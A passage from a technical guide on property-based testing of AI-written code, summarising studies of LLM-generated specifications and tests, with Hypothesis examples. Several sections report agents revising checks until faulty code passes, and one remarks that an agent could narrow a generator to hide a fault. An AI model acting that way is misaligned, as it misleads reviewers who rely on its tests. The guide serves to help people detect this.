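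Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often each kind occurs. They gave three models 903 incorrect C programs that people had submitted to programming contests, along with each contest's requirement. They asked for a formal specification of each program without saying that the code was wrong. A verifier checked the code against each specification. The check should fail if the specification follows the requirement.

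| Result | Specifications, out of 2,709 |
|---|---|
| Matched the requirement, and the program failed | 676 |
| Did not match the requirement, but the program failed anyway | 368 |
| Misled, so the wrong program passed | 111 |
| Weak, so the wrong program passed | 74 |
| Could not be classified reliably | 501 |
| Was not valid in the specification language | 979 |

In total, 185 specifications let a wrong program pass, and 60% of those were misled. With GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, only 33 specifications let a wrong program pass, but 27 of them were misled. The exact split is uncertain, because the researchers classified the specifications automatically by running test cases, and the labels agreed only moderately with human judgement. The researchers had also switched off the models' extended reasoning.

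The larger problem is that only a quarter of the attempts produced a specification that matched the requirement. Most of the other failed verifications are not reliable evidence about the program. A reviewer who treated every failure as proof of a bug would often be right here, since all 903 programs were wrong, but would reject many correct programs elsewhere.

In a separate test on 500 correct programs, specifications passed verification most often when the models had only the code (23% of the time, compared with 18% when they also had the requirement). One program counted the cells in a diamond-shaped grid with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 had only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and the verifier accepted it at once. When it also had the requirement, it defined the count step by step, as the requirement did, and the verifier could not complete the proof.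 The copied specification was easy to prove because it repeated the code, so a wrong formula would also have passed.

Letting the models revise their specifications after feedback from the verifier raised the success rate on both correct and incorrect programs. But on the incorrect programs, GPT-5.5 did best after one round of revision and then got worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that further rounds may make a specification fit the faulty code more closely. An agent that keeps editing a specification until its code passes runs the same risk.

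### When existing behaviour is the standard

Mining is most reliable when the existing behaviour is mostly what people want. A mature library is one such case, because many users have relied on its behaviour and complained about its faults. Its documentation and callers also provide evidence from outside the code under test.

A second case is refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing its behaviour. If an agent is asked to make the corrected `split` faster, the faster version should return the same results as the corrected one. Even the accidental rule that larger shares come first may be worth checking, because another part of the app may depend on it.

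Mining a program before and after an agent's change can also help show what the change affected. Ernst and colleagues tried this with two programmers who were adding an operator to a 563-line C program that had no comments. The programmers expected one position in an array always to be smaller than another, but Daikon's rule allowed the two to be equal. They looked up the runs in which the positions were equal and found the program writing past the end of a 100-element array, an error apparently unnoticed despite 5,542 existing test cases. After the change, the researchers mined the program again. Most rules were the same as before, which suggested that the rest of the program still worked as it had, and a rule that differed in the new code differed as the programmers expected.

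A reviewer could use the same comparison on an agent's repair of `split`. If the inputs included uneven bills, the rule "all shares are equal" would disappear and "the shares add up to the total" would appear. A repair should cause these changes, but they would be a warning if the agent had claimed only to speed up the function. Both versions need to run on the same inputs, because new tests can change the rules on their own. In the C program, one rule changed from "at least 0" to "between 0 and 98" when the number of tests rose from 1,000 to 3,000.

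New code has no earlier version to compare with and no record of use. If an agent writes the function, its documentation and its tests together, one misunderstanding can affect all three. Suppose an agent is asked to divide a whole bill "as evenly as possible" and takes this to mean "equally". It might document equal shares, test only bills that divide exactly, and return equal shares every time. A property miner would then find that all three sources support "all shares are equal". Rejecting that property requires checking it against the original request, because equal shares don't always add up to the whole bill.

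## Deriving properties from the written requirements

A request often contains enough to write a list of properties before any code exists. Taken phrase by phrase, the request for `split` gives the three properties in its Hypothesis test and one more:

| Words in the request | Property |
|---|---|
| "divides a sum" | The shares add up to the total |
| "in whole cents" | Every share is a whole number |
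| "as evenly as possible" | No two shares differ by more than one cent |
| "among `n` people" | There are `n` shares |

The new property is that every share is a whole number of cents. Without it, a function that charged three people three and a third cents each for a 10-cent bill would pass, because there are three shares, they are equal and they add up to 10. Someone who looked only at the corrected code would have little reason to think of this property, because that code never produces a fraction.

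The request also leaves some questions open, such as who pays the extra cent and what `split` should do with zero people or a negative total. Someone has to answer these or decide that any answer is acceptable.

### How seeing the code affects the checks

Models that write tests from faulty code often record the fault as correct behaviour. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted small faults in 145 pull requests from three Python projects and kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed lines. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it.

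One fault planted in the scientific library SciPy inverted the check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error. The generated test required that error. When the researchers replayed the projects' later changes, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed on the faulty code at the end, and would have failed as soon as someone fixed it. The procedure made this outcome likely because the model revised each test until it passed on the code provided, but existing test generators work the same way.

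*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) reported that a model was worse at recognising correct assertions when the code shown with them was faulty.

A written rule can counteract this. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026), models wrote small Python functions from short tickets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests from either the ticket alone or the ticket plus a list of about five rules. Both versions had the same number of tests, and the ticket-only prompt asked for invalid inputs and edge cases. On eight tasks, the rule-based tests caught all 30 faulty programs, while the ticket-only tests caught 18.

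In a follow-up with 24 faulty programs, the researchers also showed the test writer the code. The ticket-only tests had caught 7 of these programs, but caught none when the test writer could see the code. The rule-based tests caught all 24 either way.

The gap was this large partly because the researchers chose tickets that left out edge cases and put those cases in the rules. Rule-based tests had no advantage on 24 problems from the HumanEval benchmark, whose descriptions are already fairly complete. They caught 13 of 22 faulty programs, while ticket-only tests caught 14.

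Writing the rules down seems to help even when an agent infers them from code. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026), Tufano, McClure and colleagues at Google had an agent write a plain-language contract of preconditions and postconditions before it wrote any tests. With five attempts per bug, it caught 63.2% of 90 real bugs, compared with 53.4% for an agent that went straight to the tests. However, both agents worked from the corrected code, and the researchers then ran the tests on the buggy version. An agent reviewing new code would not have a corrected version to work from.

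### Requirements first, code second

Spec-Driven PBT, the method that Shukla and colleagues published in November 2026, uses both the requirements and the code, but for different purposes. The prompt takes the agent through six steps:

1. Read the requirements and write a first list of invariants in plain language, without opening the source code.
2. Read the code to find inputs and sequences of operations that might break an invariant. The agent may add to the list or revise it, but may not treat the code as the standard of correctness.
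3. Choose a few invariants that seem likely to expose serious bugs.
4. Turn them into Hypothesis tests.
5. Run the tests. Check that each failure is legitimate, and try harder inputs where a test passes.
6. Report each bug with its counterexample and a suggested fix.

The list stays in a file called `invariants.md`, so a reviewer can compare it with the requirements without reading the code or the tests.

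The requirements for one of the tested applications, a photo-sharing service, included the sentence "Following a public account takes effect immediately." The agent tested this rule on pairs of accounts with six different histories, and the rule failed for one of the histories. If Ann asked to follow Ben while Ben's account was private, and Ben then made the account public, Ann's request stayed pending even when she tried again. The code found the old request and returned its status without checking whether the account was still private. Knowledge of the code can help an agent decide which histories to try, even when the rule itself comes from the requirements.

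Shukla and colleagues compared the method with an adapted version of the agent from Maaz and colleagues, which received the code but not the requirements. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 5 and tested 25 applications that other agents had built from product requirements documents. Without being told which method had produced each failing test, a separate Opus 5 reviewer judged the failing tests and grouped those that exposed the same bug.

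The reviewer identified 169 distinct candidate bugs. Both methods found 70 of them, the requirements-led method alone found 56 and the code-led method alone found 43. The requirements-led agent wrote 566 tests and the code-led agent 1,384, at a similar cost of about $8 per application. The bugs that only one method found were of different kinds:

| Kind of bug | Found only by the requirements-led method | Found only by the code-led method |
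|---|---|---|
| Invalid or unusual input | 9 | 21 |
| Wrong calculations or search results, and mismatches between components | 15 | 8 |
| Forbidden states, outdated values and lost data | 19 | 5 |
| Overlapping or half-finished operations | 7 | 4 |
| Access, identity and untrusted content | 6 | 5 |

In an application modelled on GitHub, two people could commit to the same branch at once and both receive confirmation, but one commit would vanish from the branch's history. The requirements-led agent found this bug by testing the rule that history is append-only. The code-led agent also tested overlapping operations, but only where the code documented a guarantee about them, and the function that handled commits had no documentation.

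The code-led agent did better where different parts of the code treated similar values differently, a level of detail that few requirements documents cover. In an online shop, some pages showed a clear error message when given a malformed number, while others crashed. In an events application, the registration form checked a username as typed, but the database stored a standardised spelling of it, so members with certain characters in their usernames couldn't log in again.

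Both methods found a bug in how a chat application handled removing people from a group. The requirements let members remove anyone who didn't have a higher rank than they did. The function that removed people followed this rule, but the setting that controlled the "remove" button wrongly excluded people of equal rank. The code-led agent noticed that the two disagreed, but without the requirements it had no basis for choosing between them, and its suggested fix would have changed the correct one.

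The totals in this comparison are weaker evidence than the examples. The requirements-led method found 126 candidate bugs and the code-led method 113, a difference that was not statistically significant. A language model decided what counted as a bug. Two of the researchers checked 25 candidates by hand and judged all genuine, although four were of uncertain practical importance.

The prompts also differed, which probably explains the smaller number of tests. In a second experiment with closely matched prompts, one agent wrote its list from the requirements alone and the other from the code alone, and neither could change the meaning of its list afterwards. This time the requirements-led agent wrote more tests (704 against 502) but found fewer candidate bugs (78 against 117). The agent restricted to the requirements evidently missed a lot, which is why Spec-Driven PBT lets the agent add invariants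 after reading the code.

The difference in what the methods find looks more reliable. In the matched experiment, the two agents had only 37 of 158 bugs in common. When Shukla and colleagues ran each of the original methods three times, input-handling bugs made up 26% to 27% of the requirements-led agent's finds and 42% to 48% of the code-led agent's. For a team that can afford both, it therefore makes sense to run both. But the benefit depends on having requirements that describe what users want. On PBT-Bench, a set of bugs planted in Python libraries, both agents worked from the same technical documentation and found mostly the same bugs.

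### Checks that demand too much

A check can also fail by requiring something that the specification doesn't, which is called over-assertion. Someone who had seen the corrected `split` might add this line to its test:

```python
assert shares == sorted(shares, reverse=True)
```

The line copies the order in which the corrected function lists the shares, with the larger ones first. It would reject `[3, 3, 4]` for 10 cents split among three people, even though the request allows that result. An agent that took the failure seriously would then change correct code.

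The same assertion can be right for a different task. One of Haeri and Ghelichi's tasks is also a bill splitter, but its written rules give the extra cents to the first recipients, so `[3, 3, 4]` is a bug there. So nobody can tell from the assertion and the code alone whether the assertion goes too far.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuardBench*, measured how often coding agents write checks that match a requirement exactly. The benchmark, released in October, has 291 tasks based on 30 features of 13 open-source Python projects. To build it, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 split each feature's description into separate requirements, copying them from the description so that details of the code would not slip in. Each task then needed two kinds of implementation besides the correct one:

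- A violating implementation breaks the requirement but still passes the project's original tests. Opus 5 wrote it, along with inputs that make the violation visible.
- A valid alternative satisfies the requirement but differs from the correct implementation elsewhere. For this, the researchers reused violating implementations of other requirements of the same feature.

GPT-5.6-sol, a model from a different company, had to confirm by majority vote that each violating implementation broke only the requirement it was meant to break. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 tasks and agreed with 98% of the decisions.

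In one task, a method of the plotting library seaborn must return a copy of a plot and leave the original unchanged. The violating implementation returns a copy but also changes the original. A check that only tests whether the result is a new object would accept this implementation, so the check must also examine the original after the call.

For each task, an agent received the requirement, the project's code and a reference implementation. It had instructions to treat the requirement as the standard, and no information about whether the reference was correct. It then wrote a set of test inputs and checks that had to work on any other valid input too. Zhong and colleagues called the result faithful if the checks rejected the violating implementation and accepted both the correct one and the valid alternatives. These are the results when the reference was correct:

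| Model running the agent | Violations detected | False alarms | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

Even the best agent failed on more than a third of the tasks. GPT-5.6-sol had a clearly higher detection rate than GLM-5.3, but it also raised more false alarms, which cancelled the advantage.

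Better test inputs would catch only some of the missed violations. When the researchers reran the checks on inputs known to expose each violation, the checks still failed to catch about three quarters of the violations missed by Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about half of those missed by GLM-5.3, and about a third of those missed by GPT-5.6-sol.

The false-alarm rates would be lower in practice. A valid alternative satisfies the requirement under test but breaks another requirement of the same feature, so a check that rejects one is rejecting buggy code, though for the wrong reason. On a subset of 100 tasks, false-alarm rates ranged from 12% to 23%, while the agents rejected the fully correct implementation on 0% to 15% of tasks. However, each task has only a few alternatives, so the benchmark misses any over-assertion that none of them reveals.

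Zhong and colleagues then repeated those 100 tasks with the violating implementation as the reference. This is closer to the situation of an agent checking new code that may be wrong.

| Model running the agent | Faithful, correct → faulty reference | Violations detected | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65% → 46% | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52% → 21% | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% |
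| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% → 28% | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68% → 39% | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% |

Each agent's faithfulness fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. When their own checks rejected the reference, agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always blamed the checks, and often ended up with checks that accepted the faulty code. Agents running on GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro blamed the code instead, so they detected almost as many violations as before. But their checks also included conditions that were not in the requirement, and rejected the correct implementation much more often.

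These results seem to conflict with Haeri and Ghelichi's, where written rules gave complete protection against faulty code. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. Haeri and Ghelichi used small functions with obvious omissions, and the model wrote its tests in one go. In SpecGuardBench, the faults were subtle enough to pass a real project's tests, and the agents could run their checks on the reference and reconsider them after a failure. Telling the agents to follow the requirement did not stop them from changing checks to suit the code.

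A faithful check tests only what the requirement covers, as one of the successful answers shows. A function in the astronomy library astropy must raise a specific type of error for any value other than an empty value, text or a cosmology object. GPT-5.6-sol's check used the input to determine whether this rule applied, and required the error only if it did. Otherwise it accepted any result, even for text that didn't name a real cosmology, because the requirement didn't cover that case.

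### Writing and reviewing the list

The safest way to apply these findings is to have an agent that has not seen the implementation write the properties. It needs the requirements and the functions' names and inputs, but not their code. In the matched experiment by Shukla and colleagues, no requirements-led agent opened the source before finishing its list, according to the logs, so an instruction was enough there, but withholding the files is more certain. Afterwards, an agent can read the code to look for inputs that might violate the properties. It should label any further properties it derives from the code, so that a reviewer knows to check them against the requirements.

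A model working from a short request will still leave things out. Haeri and Ghelichi asked Sonnet 4.6 to derive the rules for their eight tasks from the tickets alone. Tests based on those rules caught only 47% of the faulty programs, because the rules mostly restated the normal behaviour described in the tickets. When they asked for error and boundary conditions, the tests caught every faulty program but also rejected a third of the correct ones. For example, the model's rules required a function for reading Roman numerals to reject lower-case letters, which the intended rules allowed.

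Models can therefore list the edge cases, but they have to guess the right behaviour when the request doesn't specify it. By Haeri and Ghelichi's count, a person would have needed to add or correct only five rules across the eight tasks. All five concerned errors or boundaries, and one was for the bill splitter.

Missing rules are harder to notice than wrong ones. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid input, the tests caught only 6 faulty programs instead of 30, though the remaining tests were still accurate. When they instead added a wrong rule that endorsed the bug, the tests still caught all 30 because the correct rule was also on the list, but 17% of the tests expected wrong answers. A program that breaks only a missing rule passes all the remaining tests, so the researchers are wrong to conclude that neither problem is silent. To find the gap, a reviewer has to check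 that a property covers each sentence of the requirements.

Tufano and colleagues' results suggest which gaps to look for in a contract. In 141 runs, the contract left out the rule that the bug broke, and the tests missed the bug. The most common omissions were whole functions (35 runs), error handling (32) and changes made to data along the way (27). The system lets a developer correct the contract before the agent writes any tests, but the researchers skipped this optional step in their experiment, so they did not measure how much it helps.

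A reviewer's time is probably best spent on the plain-language list, with the sentence that justifies each property written beside it. Reading the list may not be enough, because programmers in an earlier experiment recognised wrong assertions only about half the time. It may help to look for a correct answer that each property would reject. The property "the larger shares come first" would reject `[3, 3, 4]`, which nothing in the request rules out. If the flatmates don't care who pays the extra cent, the reviewer should delete the property. Otherwise, the rule belongs in the request, where the agent that writes the code can see it too.

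## Writing the test: inputs, oracles and sequences of operations

Turning a property from the reviewed list into a test requires writing an oracle and a generator. The test can miss a fault if the oracle accepts a wrong output or the generator never produces an input that causes one.

### Four kinds of oracle

The three assertions in the test of `split` are stated conditions, which check a single output against a rule such as "the shares add up to the total". This is the most common kind of check. Naziri and colleagues had a language model classify 500 of the property-based tests that an agent wrote for ten programs. They estimate that 54% of the agent's tests relied mainly on a stated condition, 21% on a metamorphic relation, 19% on a comparison with a second implementation and 3.5% on a round trip. Most of the others checked only that the program didn't crash.

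A **round trip** applies an operation and then its inverse, which should give back the original value. Suppose the flatmates' app saves 1,205 cents as the text "12.05" and later reads it back:

```python
assert read_amount(write_amount(cents)) == cents
```

If `write_amount` drops the zero and produces "12.5", a correct `read_amount` returns 1,250 cents and the test fails. But `read_amount` might contain the matching mistake, treating the digits after the point as a plain number of cents and turning "12.5" back into 1,205. The test would then pass for every amount, while users saw the wrong price. A second check that the text always has two digits after the point would catch this.

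A **comparison with a second implementation** runs two versions on the same input. For `split`, the second version can be slow and obvious, dealing out the cents one at a time:

```python
def deal(total, n):
    shares = [0] * n
    for cent in range(total):
        shares[cent % n] += 1
    return shares
```

The test then requires `sorted(split(total, n)) == sorted(deal(total, n))`. It sorts both lists because the request doesn't specify who pays the extra cent. Keefer (2026), in *Extracting Reliable Software from Unreliable Machines*, uses the same kind of oracle for bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few boxes as possible. When asked for a fast solver, the model wrote an approximate one, which was not what Keefer wanted. A test that compares the solver with a reference implementation makes the requirement explicit. Several packings can be equally good, so comparing the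 number of boxes is safer than comparing the packings.

The comparison does not reveal a mistake that both versions share. In September 2026, Luu, a programmer with a background in randomised testing, had agents implement the compression format Zstandard under about 30 different instructions, with 160 runs of each. One instruction was to use differential testing, as this kind of comparison is also called. In 135 runs the agents made some comparison of this kind, but none wrote two full implementations. Where a comparison might have caught a bug, they had written the same code twice, with the bug in both copies.

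A **metamorphic relation** describes how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. If a bill rises by one cent, the sum of the shares should also rise by one cent:

```python
assert sum(split(total + 1, n)) == sum(split(total, n)) + 1
```

In the faulty `split`, the shares always add up to a multiple of `n`, so adding one cent to the bill either leaves their sum unchanged or raises it by `n`. The test therefore fails for every total when there is more than one person, even if the bill divides exactly. Adding `n` cents to the bill should raise every share by one cent, but the faulty version also satisfies this relation, so checking it would not reveal the fault. A function that always overcharged the first person by five cents would satisfy both relations.

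Metamorphic relations are most useful when nobody can state the right answer. A language model's reply to a prompt, for example, has no single correct wording. The agent in the study by Naziri and colleagues therefore tested the software that serves such models by checking that a reply stayed the same regardless of what other requests the server was handling.

### Inputs that constrain one another

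Hypothesis' built-in strategies draw each value separately. That works for `split`, because any total can go with any number of people. But suppose the app also accepts itemised bills, in which the amounts people ordered must add up to the total. If a test drew three amounts of up to 100 cents and a separate total between 0 and 300, the total would equal their sum in one draw out of 301.

The test could discard the invalid bills with a Hypothesis function called `assume`, but almost nothing would be left. Since January 2026, Hypothesis has given up when it is 99% confident that fewer than 1% of inputs would pass, as would happen here. A custom generator avoids the problem by building only valid bills:

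```python
@st.composite
def itemised_bills(draw):
    items = draw(st.lists(st.integers(0, 10_000), min_size=1))
    return sum(items), items
```

The generator draws the amounts first and computes the total from them. The Hypothesis documentation has a similar generator for ordered pairs, which draws one number and uses it as the minimum for the second.

Agents can write such generators for much more complicated inputs. Naziri and colleagues tested a function that averages data over groups of devices, where the groups must include every device exactly once. A random list of lists rarely meets this condition, so the agent's generator gave each device a random group label and then collected the devices with the same label.

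Another test checked a function in the PostgreSQL database that returns the value in a given row of a range. The generator chose the start of the range and then accepted only ends that came no earlier. It drew the sorting values from a very small set, so rows often tied. The test found a case involving tied rows where the function's result conflicted with that of another PostgreSQL function. However, it discarded every query that the server rejected, so it couldn't have detected valid queries being wrongly rejected.

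Generating inputs takes the most care when a program reads a structured format. When Luu told agents to use fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of random inputs, they mostly sent random bytes or randomly altered valid data. Most of these inputs only exercised the code that rejects invalid data. In 10 of the 160 runs, the agents generated random but well-structured inputs, and they found real bugs in half of those 10.

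Even a valid input can be too regular to expose a bug. Zstandard reads some of its data in the opposite order from how it was written, and the agents often got this wrong. Some of their tests used palindromic data, which is the same in both directions, so those tests passed despite the error.

### How many inputs are enough

If a random input triggers a fault with probability p, then none of m independent inputs triggers it with probability (1 − p)^m. The probability that at least one does is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^m.

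Suppose the generator for the faulty `split` uniformly draws a total up to a million and a number of people from 1 to 10. About 1 in n totals divides exactly among n people, which averages to about 29% across the ten group sizes. A random input therefore exposes the lost remainder about 71% of the time, and three inputs expose it more than 97% of the time.

Now suppose a different version fails only when seven people split a total divisible by 1,000. Then p is 1/10 × 1/1,000, or 1/10,000:

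| Number of inputs | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

The same formula gives an upper bound on p after a run of passes. If (1 − p)^m is 0.05, a fault with that p would escape m inputs only one time in twenty. Solving for p gives about 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 100 passes, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3%, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 passes. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of more than 30 operations.

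The bound applies only to inputs from the same generator. If the generator never draws more than six people, p for the seven-person fault is zero, and passing tests, however many, are no evidence that the fault is absent. p also doesn't measure how often users will encounter a fault. Seven people who share a flat and pay their rent in round sums would encounter this one every month.

### Why generators do not draw evenly

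Hypothesis deliberately departs from even, independent draws. Hypothesis' *Domain and distribution* separates a generator's domain, the set of inputs it can produce, from its distribution, how often it produces each one. Testers choose the domain, but Hypothesis sets the distribution because its developers believe people tune distributions towards the bugs they already suspect.

For whole numbers, the tool draws more often from the ends of the range and mixes small values with large ones. It also collects interesting-looking constants from the source files. If 777,777 appears in the code, a fault at exactly 777,777 cents is therefore easier to find than it would be with uniform sampling.

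Some faults appear only when two values are the same. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting function that drops any element equal to the one it is comparing against. Only a list with duplicates reveals the fault, and two numbers drawn uniformly from a million possibilities have a one-in-a-million chance of matching. Hypothesis therefore sometimes copies part of an earlier input into another place.

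*Conjecture, parametrization and data distribution* (MacIver, 2015) describes a similar problem with generating a list of 100 positive numbers. If each number is drawn independently and is equally likely to be positive or negative, such a list appears on average once in 2^100 attempts. The generator therefore has to make its choices depend on each other, for instance by sometimes making every number in the list positive.

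Because of these adjustments, the table above is only a rough guide to a real run. They can't help with inputs outside the domain. Hypothesis' developers recommend starting with the most general generator and adding limits only if the tests are too slow, because a limit can easily exclude the inputs that trigger a bug.

Coverage-guided fuzzing adapts the inputs during the run. The fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach something new and makes variations of them. Suppose the code has a branch for seven people and, inside it, another for totals that are multiples of 1,000. About 10 evenly distributed draws are enough to enter the first branch. The fuzzer can then keep the seven people and vary the total, which takes about 1,000 more attempts, whereas independent draws would need about 10,000 on average. Coverage doesn't help in this way if the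 fault is in ordinary arithmetic with no branch of its own. The HypoFuzz tool adds coverage feedback to Hypothesis tests.

Most fuzzers have a weak oracle because they look mainly for crashes. Naziri and colleagues ran an agent's property-based tests against specialised fuzzers for 12 hours. On two compilers and PostgreSQL, the agent's tests reached 73% to 85% as many branches as the best fuzzer, although they targeted just 30 features of each program. But 156 of the 180 bugs the researchers reported from the agent's tests were wrong results rather than crashes or hangs. The researchers suggest giving fuzzers properties to check.

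### Sequences of operations

Some faults depend on what happened before. In the tests described in Hypothesis' *Stateful tests*, the tool chooses a sequence of operations as well as their inputs. The tester defines each operation as a "rule", and can add invariants that the tool checks after every step. By default, it tries 100 sequences of up to 50 steps. Here is such a test for the flatmates' app, where person 0 pays every bill and everyone living in the flat at the time shares it:

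```python
class LedgerTest(RuleBasedStateMachine):
    bills = Bundle("bills")

    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.ledger = Ledger(people=2)

    @rule()
    def move_in(self):
        self.ledger.move_in()

    @rule(target=bills, total=st.integers(0, 1_000_000))
    def add_bill(self, total):
        return self.ledger.add_bill(payer=0, total=total)

    @rule(bill=consumes(bills))
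    def delete_bill(self, bill):
        self.ledger.delete_bill(bill)

    @invariant()
    def balances_cancel(self):
        assert sum(self.ledger.balances) == 0
```

The "bundle" stores the bills created so far, so `delete_bill` always receives one that exists. A rule can also have a precondition, for example that people may move out only when their balance is zero. Hypothesis skips the rule when its precondition isn't met.

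Suppose a bug makes the app refund a deleted bill to everyone who lives in the flat now, instead of to those who shared the bill. Ann pays 600 cents for herself and Ben, so she is owed 300 and he owes 300. Then Cy moves in and someone deletes the bill. The app takes back Ann's credit of 600 and refunds 200 to each of the three. All the balances should be zero, but Ann and Ben now owe 100 each and Cy is owed 200.

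The invariant misses this because the wrong balances still add up to zero. A stronger test compares the app with a simple model. The model keeps a list of undeleted bills and who shared each one, and recalculates every balance from that list after each step. It can use the app's own `split`, which has a separate test, so that both assign any extra cent to the same person. An example in Hypothesis' documentation tests a database in the same way, by comparing it with a Python dictionary.

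When a sequence fails, the tool shrinks it too. This failure could shrink to three steps: add a 3-cent bill, let someone move in, and delete the bill. A bill of 1 or 2 cents wouldn't trigger the failure, because the refunds happen to go to the people who paid.

### The same property as a runtime assertion

The three assertions about `split` can go into a function, `check_split(total, n, shares)`, that both the test and `split` itself call. The assertions then check every real bill and make other tests that call `split` stricter. Even a fuzzer that detects only crashes will detect a failed assertion, because the failure stops the program.

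Stated conditions are the easiest oracles to reuse in this way, since they need only the input and output of the current call. A comparison requires running a second implementation on every bill. A metamorphic relation requires another call, which is harmless for `split` but would charge people twice with `add_bill`.

Invariants over a whole system may be too slow to check after each operation. A bank with millions of accounts can't add up all its balances after every payment, but it can check that each payment's changes add up to zero. If the balances added up to zero at the start, they will still do so after the payment.

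Python skips `assert` statements when run with the optimisation option `-O`, so a check that must always run needs an ordinary `if` statement that raises an error. The developer must also decide what the program does after a check fails, such as refusing the bill and recording the failure.

### How well agents write these tests

PBT-Bench, which Jing and colleagues released in May 2026 and later extended, measures whether agents can write property-based tests that expose known faults. It has 100 problems based on 40 Python libraries, with 365 planted faults. The agent receives a faulty library with its documentation and existing tests, which all pass. The agent finds a fault if at least one of its tests fails on the faulty library and passes once the researchers repair only that fault.

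According to PBT-Bench's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Property-Based Bug Discovery*, every fault also survives a ten-minute code review. The researchers selected the faults for this, so the faults can't show how often reviewers miss faults in general.

Jing and colleagues meant the faults to be ones that generic random inputs almost never trigger. That isn't true of all of them, since Hypothesis' default strategies are enough for some at the easiest level. The faults have three levels of difficulty, and agents found fewer of the harder ones when told to write property-based tests:

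| Level | Faults | What the test must do | Found, average of eight models | Found by Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 87 | Meet at most one condition, such as a range or size | 73% | 88% |
| L2 | 184 | Meet several conditions at once | 66% | 83% |
| L3 | 94 | Make a sequence of calls, or compare several runs | 55% | 76% |

The researchers ran each of the eight original models with two prompts, three times per problem. One prompt required Hypothesis tests that covered everything in the documentation, with 200 inputs per test. The other asked for a test that failed on the current library, and agents given this prompt wrote only example-based tests. The researchers later added Opus 4.8, which they also ran in Claude Code.

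| Model | Faults found, property-based prompt | Faults found, open-ended prompt | Problems with every fault found, property-based prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.4% | 76.7% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 78.6% | Not run | 53.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 78.0% | 53.5% | 56.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.1% | 66.6% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8% | 56.2% | 37.0% |
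| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.0% | 64.2% | 38.7% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 58.1% | 37.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.3% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 42.1% | 50.1% | 21.0% |

The difference between the prompts can't be attributed to property-based testing alone. Under the open-ended prompt, Opus 4.8 usually wrote two tests and stopped after exposing one fault. It found at least one fault on 97% of problems but found every fault on only 12%. A shorter prompt raised its score as much as the full prompt did. The shorter prompt required Hypothesis and coverage of the whole specification but didn't explain which kinds of property to look for. Sonnet 4.6 found more than three quarters of the faults with example-based tests alone, even though the researchers had chosen the faults to suit property-based testing.

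When property-based tests missed a fault, the generator was often the cause. In a sample of 160 misses, 31% came from an `assume` that discarded the inputs that would have triggered the fault. One test for a fault involving duplicate values began by assuming the two values were different. Another 31% came from a generator with the wrong range, such as one that left out the control characters that a fault affected. These were accidents, but an agent could narrow a generator in the same way to hide a fault.

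More inputs would help catch some of the missed faults. A test has an 18% chance of finding a fault that affects one input in a thousand if it runs 200 inputs, and a 63% chance if it runs 1,000. But more inputs would not help a test that never calls the faulty operation. Every combination of the eight original models and two prompts missed each of two faults in at least two of its three runs. One fault was in bidict, a library for two-way dictionaries, where updating one dictionary from another replaced its contents instead of adding to them. About 70% of inputs would have triggered this fault, but agents rarely tested that kind of update. The other fault appeared only when a configuration file split one table into at least three parts, with other tables between them.

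Different combinations of model and prompt missed different faults. The best combination reliably found 87% of all the faults, and all sixteen together found 99.5%, so running tests from more than one agent may be worthwhile.

Luu's results were less encouraging, perhaps because most of the instructions only named a technique or a tool. When told to use QuickCheck, agents checked just one property in 63 of 160 runs and relied mainly on ordinary tests. No instruction improved the final code dramatically. A short set of instructions that Luu wrote scored highest. It asked agents to identify the risky parts first, choose asymmetric and boundary inputs, and generate structured data that would get past the error checks. Agents followed only some of this advice. In one run, an agent identified the reversed data as a risk but tested it with a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions.

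## Reading the results: false alarms and empty passes

A property-based test can fail because the code is wrong, because the property is wrong, or because the generator produced an input that the code never had to handle. It can also pass after checking almost nothing. Anyone who accepts or rejects an agent's code based on such tests has to tell these cases apart.

### When a test fails

Suppose the generator for the corrected `split` draws `n` from 0 upwards instead of from 1. Hypothesis reports a crash and shrinks it to `total=0, n=0`. Triage, the work of deciding what a failure means, takes four steps:

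1. Reproduce the failure by calling the function on the reported input outside the test. `split(0, 0)` crashes every time. If a failure comes and goes, the cause may be the test's own setup or the timing of the run.
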